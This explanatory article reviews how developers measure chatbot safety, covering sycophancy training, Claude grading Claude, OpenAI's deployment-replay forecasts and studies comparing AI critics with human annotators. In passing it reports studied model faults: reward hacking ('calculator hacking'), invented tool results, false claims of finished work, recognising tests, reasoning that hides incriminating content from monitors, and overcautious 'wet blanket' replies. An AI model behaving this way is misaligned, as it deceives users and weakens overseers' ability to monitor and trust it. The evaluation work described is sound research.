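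It is also unclear how far pushback causes sycophancy. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, so conversations with pushback give Claude an extra way to fail. On the other hand, a user whom Claude flatters from the first reply has no reason to push back, which would lower the rate of sycophancy in conversations with pushback.

For training, Anthropic collected ways that users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving large amounts of one-sided detail, and used them to build fictional relationship scenarios. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic does not describe how the grades then changed the model, but two graded replies are enough to form a preference pair.

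Anthropic tested the result on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies itself. This makes the test deliberately difficult, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. If the earlier replies agreed that the user's partner is manipulative, for example, the new model has to contradict an opinion it appears to have just given.

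In this *stress test*, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. The rate also fell across guidance as a whole, and a second new model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved too. In one conversation where a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. These two answers illustrate the intended change but are weak evidence for it, since Anthropic's Opus models are generally more capable than its Sonnet models.

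The halving applies to these selected conversations, so it does not mean that the rate in ordinary relationship advice fell from 25% to 12.5%. As with OpenAI's tests, the selection may also have favoured the newer model. Conversations qualified for the test because they contained sycophantic replies from prior Claude models. Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.6 was one of those models, but if it was, it was tested partly on conversations in which it had already failed.

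Anthropic states that it cannot say how much the new training data contributed, because it has no counterfactual and many other things changed between the two models. The obvious experiment would be to train Opus 4.7 twice, with and without the relationship scenarios. Without that comparison, the improvement in other domains could mean that Claude learned a general lesson from the relationship scenarios, or it could come from an unrelated improvement in the model.

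Conversations also don't show what people did with the advice. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the users would otherwise have asked. Users mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals, in 22% of cases. Others said they had turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional, and bad advice may harm them more. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

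### Claude as judge of Claude

Claude was involved at almost every stage of this study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the automated grading, and another instance of Claude graded the replies used in training. People checked only a small subset of the verdicts, in conversations that users had given permission to review.

The main danger is a blind spot that the models share. Suppose that besides the 25 sycophantic relationship conversations in every 100, there are 10 more in which Claude's flattery is too subtle for a Claude grader to detect. If training halves the visible cases and doesn't change the others, the measured rate falls by 50%, but the true rate falls from 35 to 22.5 in 100, or by 36%. If the model also learned to replace obvious flattery with the subtle kind, the true improvement would be smaller still.

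A grader may also favour related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) had nine language models answer almost 600 prompts, and had human experts and the models themselves rate the answers. After accounting statistically for judges that rate all models generously, the paper still found evidence that models favour their own answers and those of models from the same family.

This kind of favouritism matters less when a developer compares two of its own models. If a Claude grader overlooks one in five sycophantic replies from any Claude model, true rates of 40% and 20% become measured rates of 32% and 16%, and the newer model still has half the rate of the older one. Favouritism matters more for the overall figure of 9%, which it would lower, and for any comparison between Claude and another company's chatbot.

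Anthropic cites privacy as its reason for automated grading, and says it revised the graders' instructions to reduce errors. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the company also tested whether Claude models rate a conversation more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Haiku 4.5, an older, smaller model, showed clear favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

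This is reassuring about the newest graders, but the notes include no result for Sonnet 4.5, which graded the guidance study. The test also changes only what the grader is told about the author, so it would not detect a shared blind spot or a bias toward Claude's typical phrasing, which would persist under any name.

Anthropic's later assessments include some outside testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, though Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The card also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes or omissions but isn't independent. Using another company's model as a second grader would be a better check, and Anthropic could at least do this with its invented scenarios.

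OpenAI has checked some of its graders against people. For GPT-5, it had people judge claims that an automatic fact-checker had extracted from replies, and they agreed with the fact-checker 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the fact-checker tended to identify more factual errors correctly than the people did. In another test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the fall to requests to translate hateful text, which the company's policies allow. The grader had counted the permitted replies as violations. OpenAI noticed this error because the score dropped, and it might not have investigated if the error had raised the score instead.

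### The measures in later releases

By 2026, OpenAI's models scored so well on some of the fixed tests of how they respond to distress that the tests no longer distinguished between them. For GPT-5.5, released in April, the company used simulated users who hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm and try to get a bad reply. The conversation changes with the model's answers, and the grader checks every reply, whereas the older tests checked only the last.

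Even when almost all replies are acceptable, many conversations can contain a bad one. If 99% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 30 replies has a 26% chance of containing at least one bad reply. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make that share lower.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement on these tests and objected to what they measure. A grader that checks for policy violations does not measure whether the reply helped the user. In the conversation about the aircraft, a chatbot could avoid confirming the delusion, add a helpline number and still leave the user just as frightened. OpenAI's clinicians could consider the effect on the user when they rated replies, so repeating their ratings for each release would partly answer the objection.

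OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) continues the tests built from difficult production cases. It adds conversations in which no single message reveals an intention to self-harm but the whole context does. OpenAI also ran these with a safeguard that carries over safety signals from the user's other conversations. A separate set covers users under 18 and has six categories, including emotional reliance. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. It cautions against comparing these results with those in earlier system cards because the policies, graders and test sets have changed, so comparing Astra's scores with the 92% from October 2025 would not measure a year's progress.

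Anthropic's later releases show a different risk, overcorrection. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging. If a user has a sound plan to change jobs and Claude responds with a list of everything that could go wrong, the reply would get a perfect score on a test that measures only sycophancy. Developers who also measure discouragement can notice when training against sycophancy has gone too far.

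An improvement may also fail to carry over to the next model. With Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that some replies to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It addressed most of this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Such a change is quick, but OpenAI has noted that system prompts have a more limited effect than training. Companies that build their own products on Claude also do not automatically get the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic therefore tests such conversations without the system prompt, to see the underlying model more clearly. For Opus 5, released in July, it reports results on users' wellbeing similar to those of Opus 4.8, although in some conversations about reducing harm the replies were longer and more detailed than they should have been.

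## Replaying old conversations with a new model

Tests built from difficult conversations can show whether a new model handles cases that defeated an older one, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Deployment Simulation*, a method for forecasting that rate before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried it on conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It has five steps:

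1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. A critic searches the new replies for kinds of fault that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. For each listed fault, a critic with a fixed prompt labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same critics label real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

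No user ever sees the new reply, so step 3 has to work without the user's reaction, which was the starting point of Sheahan's earlier search.

Anthropic also continued old conversations in its stress test, but it chose ones that had gone wrong. OpenAI samples conversations at random, which allows it to forecast a rate. The method simulates only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, though a single reply is weak evidence of habits that build up over a long dialogue.

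### The conversations and the graders

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing a tool's results, pretending to work in the background and reasoning about being in a test. For most of these nine, the grader needed the model's private reasoning as well as its reply.

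OpenAI left out a good deal of traffic:

- conversations of users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- conversations of OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies use the models) and the coding agent Codex
- conversations with file attachments
- conversations with models other than the Thinking versions.

The forecasts therefore apply mainly to consumers' text chats with reasoning models. The sample could include the conversation about the parking fine if the man typed out the city's letter, but not if he attached it as a file.

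### Large changes and small ones

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's existing tests on "challenging prompts", which come from production conversations where earlier models misbehaved. They used both methods to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next release. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the replays correctly predicted the direction 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%, close to chance).

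Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so their scores predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the replays were still more accurate, with 9 of 10 predictions correct compared with 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. If small changes are also counted, the replays were correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

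Forecasting the exact rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy because some faults are over a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast that repeated the last model's rates would also put them in roughly the right order.

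This simple forecast turned out to be hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues scored both forecasts with a loss that measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is right:

$$\text{loss}(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the forecast rate, $N$ is the number of replies sampled after release, and $K$ is the number of those replies that the critic flags. The loss is lowest when $p$ equals $K/N$. The average loss over the 20 faults was slightly higher for the replay forecasts than for forecasts that assumed unchanged rates. The p-value was 0.66, so the result does not support the claim that replays forecast better overall.

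| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

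The replays gave better forecasts than the old rates in the first three rows and worse ones in the last three. Common faults account for most of the loss, so the excellent forecast for tool results lowered it a lot, but the bad forecasts in the last two rows raised it by more.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which favours the simple assumption. The replays were closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. Judged against GPT-5.2's actual rates, the replays forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold for eight faults and got the direction right for only five.

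Part of the problem is that this compares a simulated rate with a real one, so if the simulation undercounts a fault in every model, the new model will seem to have improved. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI therefore replayed the same kind of openings with both the old and new models and compared the results. It forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and about 30% fewer false claims of having completed a task. But it used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of faults tested, so roughly one in ten unchanged faults would appear to have changed.

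The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the only ones Williams and colleagues made without knowing the outcome. They registered a first set before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found that they had entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method. The p-value was 0.20 before the corrections. They deserve credit for publishing all the versions, but the change shows how much the result depends on a single common fault.

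### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic with its browser tool and presents this as a web search. Someone who asks about the monthly cost of a loan might assume that the figure came from a bank, when the model only calculated it. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, so training presumably rewarded something that looked like searching.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging because calculator hacking was not on the list of faults at the time. But they ran the audit after the release, and finding one fairly common fault is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

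The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations. The model and the openings were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the artificial setting. That setting explained most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the software generating the replies differed too much from ChatGPT's, a problem they say OpenAI has since addressed. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Using openings written with an older model therefore caused less error than the research on covariate shift might suggest, at least for a single reply.

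OpenAI found no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol. But its earlier simulation of GPT-5.4 missed nearly all of that model's calculator hacking, so a count after release would be more reassuring.

### The same critic before and after release

An accurate forecast suggests that the old openings resemble the new ones and that the artificial setting is realistic. It does not show that the critic is right, because the same critic labels both the replays and the real conversations. If a fault occurs in a share $r$ of replies, the critic reports a rate of

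$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

where $s$ is its recall and $f$ is the share of sound replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose a fault really occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies, and the critic catches 4 of these but also flags 30 sound replies. It reports 34 before release and 34 afterwards. The forecast is perfect, yet almost nine in ten of the flags are wrong. If the true rate then triples to 15, the reported rate rises only from 34 to 42, which would count as a small change in the study.

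Missed faults cancel out in the same way. If newer models in the GPT-5 grader's family make a factual error that the grader also makes, the grader will miss it both in the replay and in production.

Williams and colleagues define all 20 faults in their appendices and explain the sampling and statistical tests, but they don't report how often the graders agree with people. They state only that OpenAI had validated the graders for its system cards, and cite the card for GPT-5. The 75% agreement with people that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 came from a separate fact-checker, so it doesn't measure how well the graders for these 20 faults match human judgments.

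OpenAI has acknowledged some errors in these labels. In April 2026, it suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms about fabricated facts. In July, it said the grader for fabricated facts had lower precision and warned that labels for rare faults may be imprecise in general. Fabricated facts contributed more than any other fault to the replays' poor result compared with assuming unchanged rates, so grader errors may explain part of that result.

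The reported rates also depend heavily on the measuring system. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would count as harassment. In July, it estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but when it measured both models with the new system, it found no significant difference. Most of the apparent fall must therefore be due to changes in the measurement or the sample. OpenAI had changed the system so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the actual rates. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi welcomed the greater attention to production traffic but complained that many measurements are not comparable with those in earlier cards.

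OpenAI has published a comparison with human labels for a different critic, which monitors coding agents. In that comparison, the critic's recall was 97.6% on 21 internal transcripts that people had labelled as serious misconduct and 69% on 63 borderline transcripts. These samples are small, and if OpenAI used the critic to help find the transcripts, the recall figures are probably too high.

A critic can also become less accurate from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessors'. A critic that relies on that reasoning could record less deception even if the model deceives people just as often, and the forecast would still match the outcome.

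### Faults too rare to forecast

OpenAI says its experiments cannot measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain one case on average, and more than a third of replays that size would contain none. ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a fault just below this limit could still occur about 12,000 times a day.

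An unlisted fault must be more common than a listed one for the audit to discover it. The audit found no new kind of misconduct in 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, so Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. They assume that the audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times. OpenAI's tests of the coding monitor give some reason to doubt that assumption. When OpenAI removed the description of a type of misconduct from the monitor's prompt, the monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases at some higher level of concern, but rated less than half of them severe enough for the level that people mainly review.

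For rarer dangers, developers still need tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues also suggest replaying more of the risky conversations, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. But even a large sample of old conversations may contain nothing that prompts a new model to misuse a tool that earlier models did not have.

### Whether the model notices the replay

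Since models may behave differently in tests, Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 could recognise the replays. They had a separate copy of the model guess which conversations were tests, and had critics search GPT-5.2's private reasoning for mentions of being tested or monitored.

| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Replays | Artificial tests for scheming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The copy classified the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
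| The model wrote that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

By all three measures, replays are much closer to real use than the artificial tests. The copy apparently recognised the tests mainly from obvious clues, such as questions in exam format. The challenging prompts come from real conversations, so replays probably have a smaller advantage over them. The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

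Replays with tools are harder because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

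More recent results are less reassuring about whether models recognize tests. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, whose reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73, and the gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a test. Suspicions that a model did not write down could still have affected the results.

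### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Anyone can download WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, whereas few outsiders can obtain a company's production conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the fault rates with those in production. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old. Replays of recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have less of a given fault, they were right 63.9% of the time.

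Some estimates were much less accurate than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) studied five models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Errors were much larger for the six faults most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as false claims of finished work, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. However, calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 did appear in the replayed WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to that in production.

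Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, Sheahan and Carroll's average error for misconduct rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but their estimates of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. If a chatbot confidently states a 30-day deadline, an auditor can't tell whether its reasoning contained any doubt.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that Anthropic's researchers had also tested with invented scenarios, the two methods produced almost identical rankings. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may largely measure general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

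Auditors can therefore use WildChat to look for common conversational faults and roughly compare companies. They can't confirm the resulting rates without production data, and OpenAI has tested the approach only on its own models. But they can publish the new replies to WildChat's public conversations and have people label a sample, which would test both the critic and the chatbot.

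## Studies that compare critics with human annotators

People label a sample of conversations, and their labels are the standard for checking the critic. But two people often disagree about the same reply, and then the critic can't match both.

### How far people agree with one another

The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to users in distress for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. This limits how well any critic can do against them. Suppose every clinician has the same probability $p$ of giving the right verdict, their errors are independent, and the only verdicts are "acceptable" and "not acceptable". Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

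$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 71 to 77% then implies that each clinician is right 82 to 87% of the time. A critic that never made a mistake would still disagree with a single clinician in 13 to 18% of cases. In practice clinicians probably share some errors, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

People agree more often when the question is narrower. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules against chatbot behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment, such as flattery, claims to have a human life and tricks for prolonging a conversation. Six annotators, working in pairs, decided whether each of 90 replies broke a particular rule. The two annotators in a pair agreed on 88.9% of replies. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.76. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 across pairs, though each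 pair read only 30 replies.

A second check used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. People agreed in 95% of cases on whether a chatbot had invented personal information about itself, such as a childhood, which is plain from the text. They agreed in only 75% of cases on whether it had used casual or halting speech to seem human, which requires guessing the purpose of the wording. With 20 replies per rule, the 75% figure could easily be off by ten points.

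Scales leave more room for disagreement than yes-or-no questions. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, had three graduate-level researchers rate 70 dialogues from 1 to 10 on tone, empathy, ethical guidance and engagement with what the user had said. Reliability was between 0.68 and 0.72, which the paper describes as moderate to strong. But this measure, an intraclass correlation, applies to the average of the three ratings. A standard formula gives the reliability of one annotator, $r_1$, from the reliability $r_k$ of an average over $k$ annotators:

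$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k}$$

If the combined ratings of three annotators have a reliability of 0.70, a single annotator's reliability is only 0.44. A developer who checks a critic against just one annotator is therefore using a very noisy standard.

Human annotators can disagree or make mistakes even when they spend a long time on each conversation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three trained annotators scored 242 retail and telecom conversations with automated voice agents, taking 24 to 36 minutes per conversation. For one group of telecom conversations, their averages for the number of turns the agent needed to recover from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. For another, two annotators' scores imply that the agent requested 113% of the confirmations it was required to request, which is impossible under the study's definition. Presumably,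 not all the annotators were applying that definition.

The annotators in these studies also come from a narrow range of backgrounds. Huang and colleagues used members of their own research group, who may share an understanding of the rules that outsiders lack. They warn that their labels may not transfer to other languages, cultures or groups of users. Six colleagues may agree that a compliment is excessive, but that doesn't show that other readers would see it as more than ordinary politeness.

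### Agreement between critics and people

Two further studies concern AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. For *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model played the user and tried to provoke the companion into a specified kind of harmful behaviour. People and three critics labelled the resulting dialogues safe or unsafe.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) uses real conversations with the companion app Replika, taken from screenshots on Reddit. One annotator assigned each conversation to one of eight categories of harm or to a ninth for no harm. The researchers compared each label with the category that received the most votes from 20 language models.

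| Study | Material | Annotators | Critic | Agreement with people | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 90 single replies | 6, two per reply | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| | | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.72 |
| | | | GPT-5.4 | 81.1% | 0.60 |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | 180 single replies | 6, two per reply | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 0.65 |
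| | | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| | | | GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 0.44 |
| Liao and colleagues | 390 simulated dialogues | Number not stated | Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 0.95 |
| | | | Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 0.84 |
| | | | GPT-4o | – | 0.78 |
| Ren and colleagues | 2,123 Replika conversations | 1 | Top vote of 20 models | – | 0.59 |
| Deng and colleagues | 70 simulated dialogues | 3 | GPT-4o | Rank correlation of 0.34 to 0.65 | – |
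| Singh and colleagues | 242 voice-agent conversations | 3 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Average scores only | – |

The two checks by Huang and colleagues are the easiest to interpret because they also measured how often people agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.05 of the human kappa in the first check and within 0.08 in the second. On some rules, it agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other, such as expressions of emotion, where the rates were 92.5% and 85%. This can happen when annotators make occasional mistakes on different items and the critic doesn't repeat them.

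### Why the figures differ

The kappas range from 0.44 to 0.95, but they can't be used to rank critics across studies because the critics answered different questions.

Liao and colleagues asked about one behaviour at a time, such as whether a companion had declared its love for somebody else. Ren and colleagues asked for the best of nine categories, so the annotator and the models could agree that a reply was harmful but disagree about whether to call it control or manipulation. Their conversations were also harder to classify. Ren and colleagues first ran six models over the collection. For about 70% of the annotator's sample, they chose conversations that four of the six had classified as unsafe, because the models were uncertain about them. Agreement would probably have been higher on a random sample, where most conversations are easier to classify.

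The same model can even give conflicting verdicts when the question is worded differently. For a separate test, Liao and colleagues derived safe and unsafe labels from Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on simulated dialogues. They then gave the model parts of those dialogues and asked whether the latest reply fell into any of 13 categories of harm. Its answers matched the labels only 72% of the time. The test was difficult because the "safe" examples were the openings of dialogues that later went wrong. Still, human disagreement can't explain the difference, because the same model produced both the verdicts and the answers.

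**Few unsafe cases.** The share of unsafe conversations matters too. The percentages that Liao and colleagues report for each chatbot can be converted into numbers of dialogues, out of about 130 per chatbot:

| Chatbot playing the companion | Dialogues that people called unsafe | Kappa, Claude Sonnet 5 | Kappa, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kappa, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
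| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, produced 57 of the 67 unsafe dialogues. The overall kappa of 0.95 is therefore mostly evidence that Claude Sonnet 5 can recognise that model's faults.

The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash as a companion are more relevant to a developer with a modern chatbot. According to the published rates and kappas, GPT-4o flagged seven of its dialogues as unsafe and human annotators flagged six, but only one dialogue was flagged by both. GPT-4o and the annotators still agreed on 91% of the dialogues, because nearly all were safe. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all six that the annotators had, plus three others. Gemini 3.8 Flash, judging its own dialogues, flagged two of the six. That might be bias towards its own output, but Gemini was also more lenient than the annotators with GPT-4o mini,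 and six cases are too few to tell.

The share of dialogues judged unsafe also depends on which model plays the user. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 18.65% of the dialogues unsafe when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and 5.13% when GPT-4o mini did. A different simulated user could therefore have changed the kappas even if the critics stayed the same.

When a rubric's criteria are unclear, critics' scores can differ widely from human scores. In the voice-agent study, Singh and colleagues measured how often the agent got the customer's explicit confirmation before an irreversible action, such as a cancellation or a charge. In the telecom conversations, human annotators scored the agent 0.99, while GPT-4.1 gave it 0.20 and GPT-5 gave it 0.19.

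Under the paper's definitions, a high score means that the agent nearly always asked for confirmation, so the critics' low scores mean that they found many more unconfirmed actions than people did. The paper concludes the opposite, that people recorded far more "safety events" than the critics and applied a stricter standard.

The critics' scores are better evidence of an unclear rubric than of a general tendency to miss or exaggerate danger. The study has two measures with almost the same definition, safety recall and confirmation recall, both meant to show how often the agent asked for a confirmation when one was required. GPT-5 gave 0.20 on the first and nearly 1.00 on the second. Singh and colleagues suggest that the critics were confused when the agent handed a risky request to a human colleague, which could count as a safe decision or as a failure to finish the task.

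The study also compares average scores rather than verdicts on each conversation. If a person and a critic each find a fault in 20 of 100 conversations, their averages are identical even if they never flag the same conversation. So the close agreement on some other measures, such as how efficiently the agent used its turns, doesn't show that the critics could identify the inefficient conversations.

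In the second check by Huang and colleagues, three critics judged the same replies under the same rules, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.65 comes from the critics. But Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage, because the researchers had revised the rules until its verdicts matched their own reading, and members of the same group then supplied the human labels. Another critic might interpret the wording of the rules differently, and other annotators might agree with it.

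The critics agreed least about speech meant to seem human and about "engagement hooks", which extend a conversation beyond what the user asked for. GPT-5.4 found a hook in 79.3% of the replies it checked for one, and Claude in 49.3%. A chatbot trained on GPT-5.4's verdicts would presumably learn to ask far fewer follow-up questions, including some that users need. In the parking case, it might not ask which city issued the fine.

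All three critics nevertheless ranked the chatbots in almost the same order. They gave Grok 4.7 the lowest violation rate and Grok 3 the highest, and the rank correlation between any two critics was at least 0.96. Pairs of critics agreed on only 74 to 86% of individual replies, but many of these disagreements affect every chatbot alike, so they change the rates more than the ranking. A developer comparing two models' behavior can therefore tolerate a less accurate critic than a developer who trains a model on each verdict.

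**Seeing the critic's answer first.** Ren and colleagues measured their kappa of 0.59 before the annotator saw the models' predictions. The annotator then revised the labels using those predictions as a reference, and Ren and colleagues tested the models against the revised labels. GPT-4o matched them 86% of the time, but it was one of the 20 models whose predictions the annotator had consulted.

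Annotators who reconsider their labels after seeing a critic's answers correct slips, so the revised labels may well be better. They also tend to agree more with the critic. Suppose an annotator and a critic independently agree on 70 of 100 conversations, and the annotator then adopts the critic's answer in half of the disputed cases. Agreement rises to 85%, although the critic hasn't changed. The new figure is more accurate if the annotator was wrong in those 15 cases, but less accurate if the annotator was right and the critic's explanation was merely persuasive.

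The same doubt applies to any audit in which people read a critic's verdict and mark it right or wrong. These audits are quick and can expose invented evidence or a misread rule. But they measure whether people accept the critic's decisions, which is easier for a critic to achieve than having people make the same decisions independently. McAleese and colleagues had this problem with CriticGPT because the contractors who confirmed its complaints had read its critiques first. An annotator who labels the conversation before opening the critic's verdict can provide an independent judgment and then check the verdict for errors.

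### Simulated and selected conversations

None of the five studies used a random sample of a general chatbot's production conversations. Liao et al. and Deng et al. had language models play difficult users. Deng et al.'s simulated user follows a script in which tension rises from mild detachment through blame to a direct challenge, and the user reaffirms their position in the last turns. Real users may instead calm down, change the subject or leave.

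The Replika conversations are real, but people chose to post them on Reddit, probably because something in them was funny or disturbing. Models then selected the ones that might be harmful. As a result, 78% of the final collection is unsafe. Faults are far rarer in production, so a critic that does well on this collection could still raise mostly false alarms in real use.

Huang and colleagues started from messages that real users sent to ChatGPT, but language models rewrote two-thirds of the final set to make violations more likely. As a check, the researchers showed seven people pairs of messages and asked which one a real user had written. People chose correctly only 29% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the result suggests that the two kinds of message differ noticeably and that the rewritten ones look more like what people expect a real message to be.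 The researchers instead take it as proof that the rewritten messages are indistinguishable from real ones.

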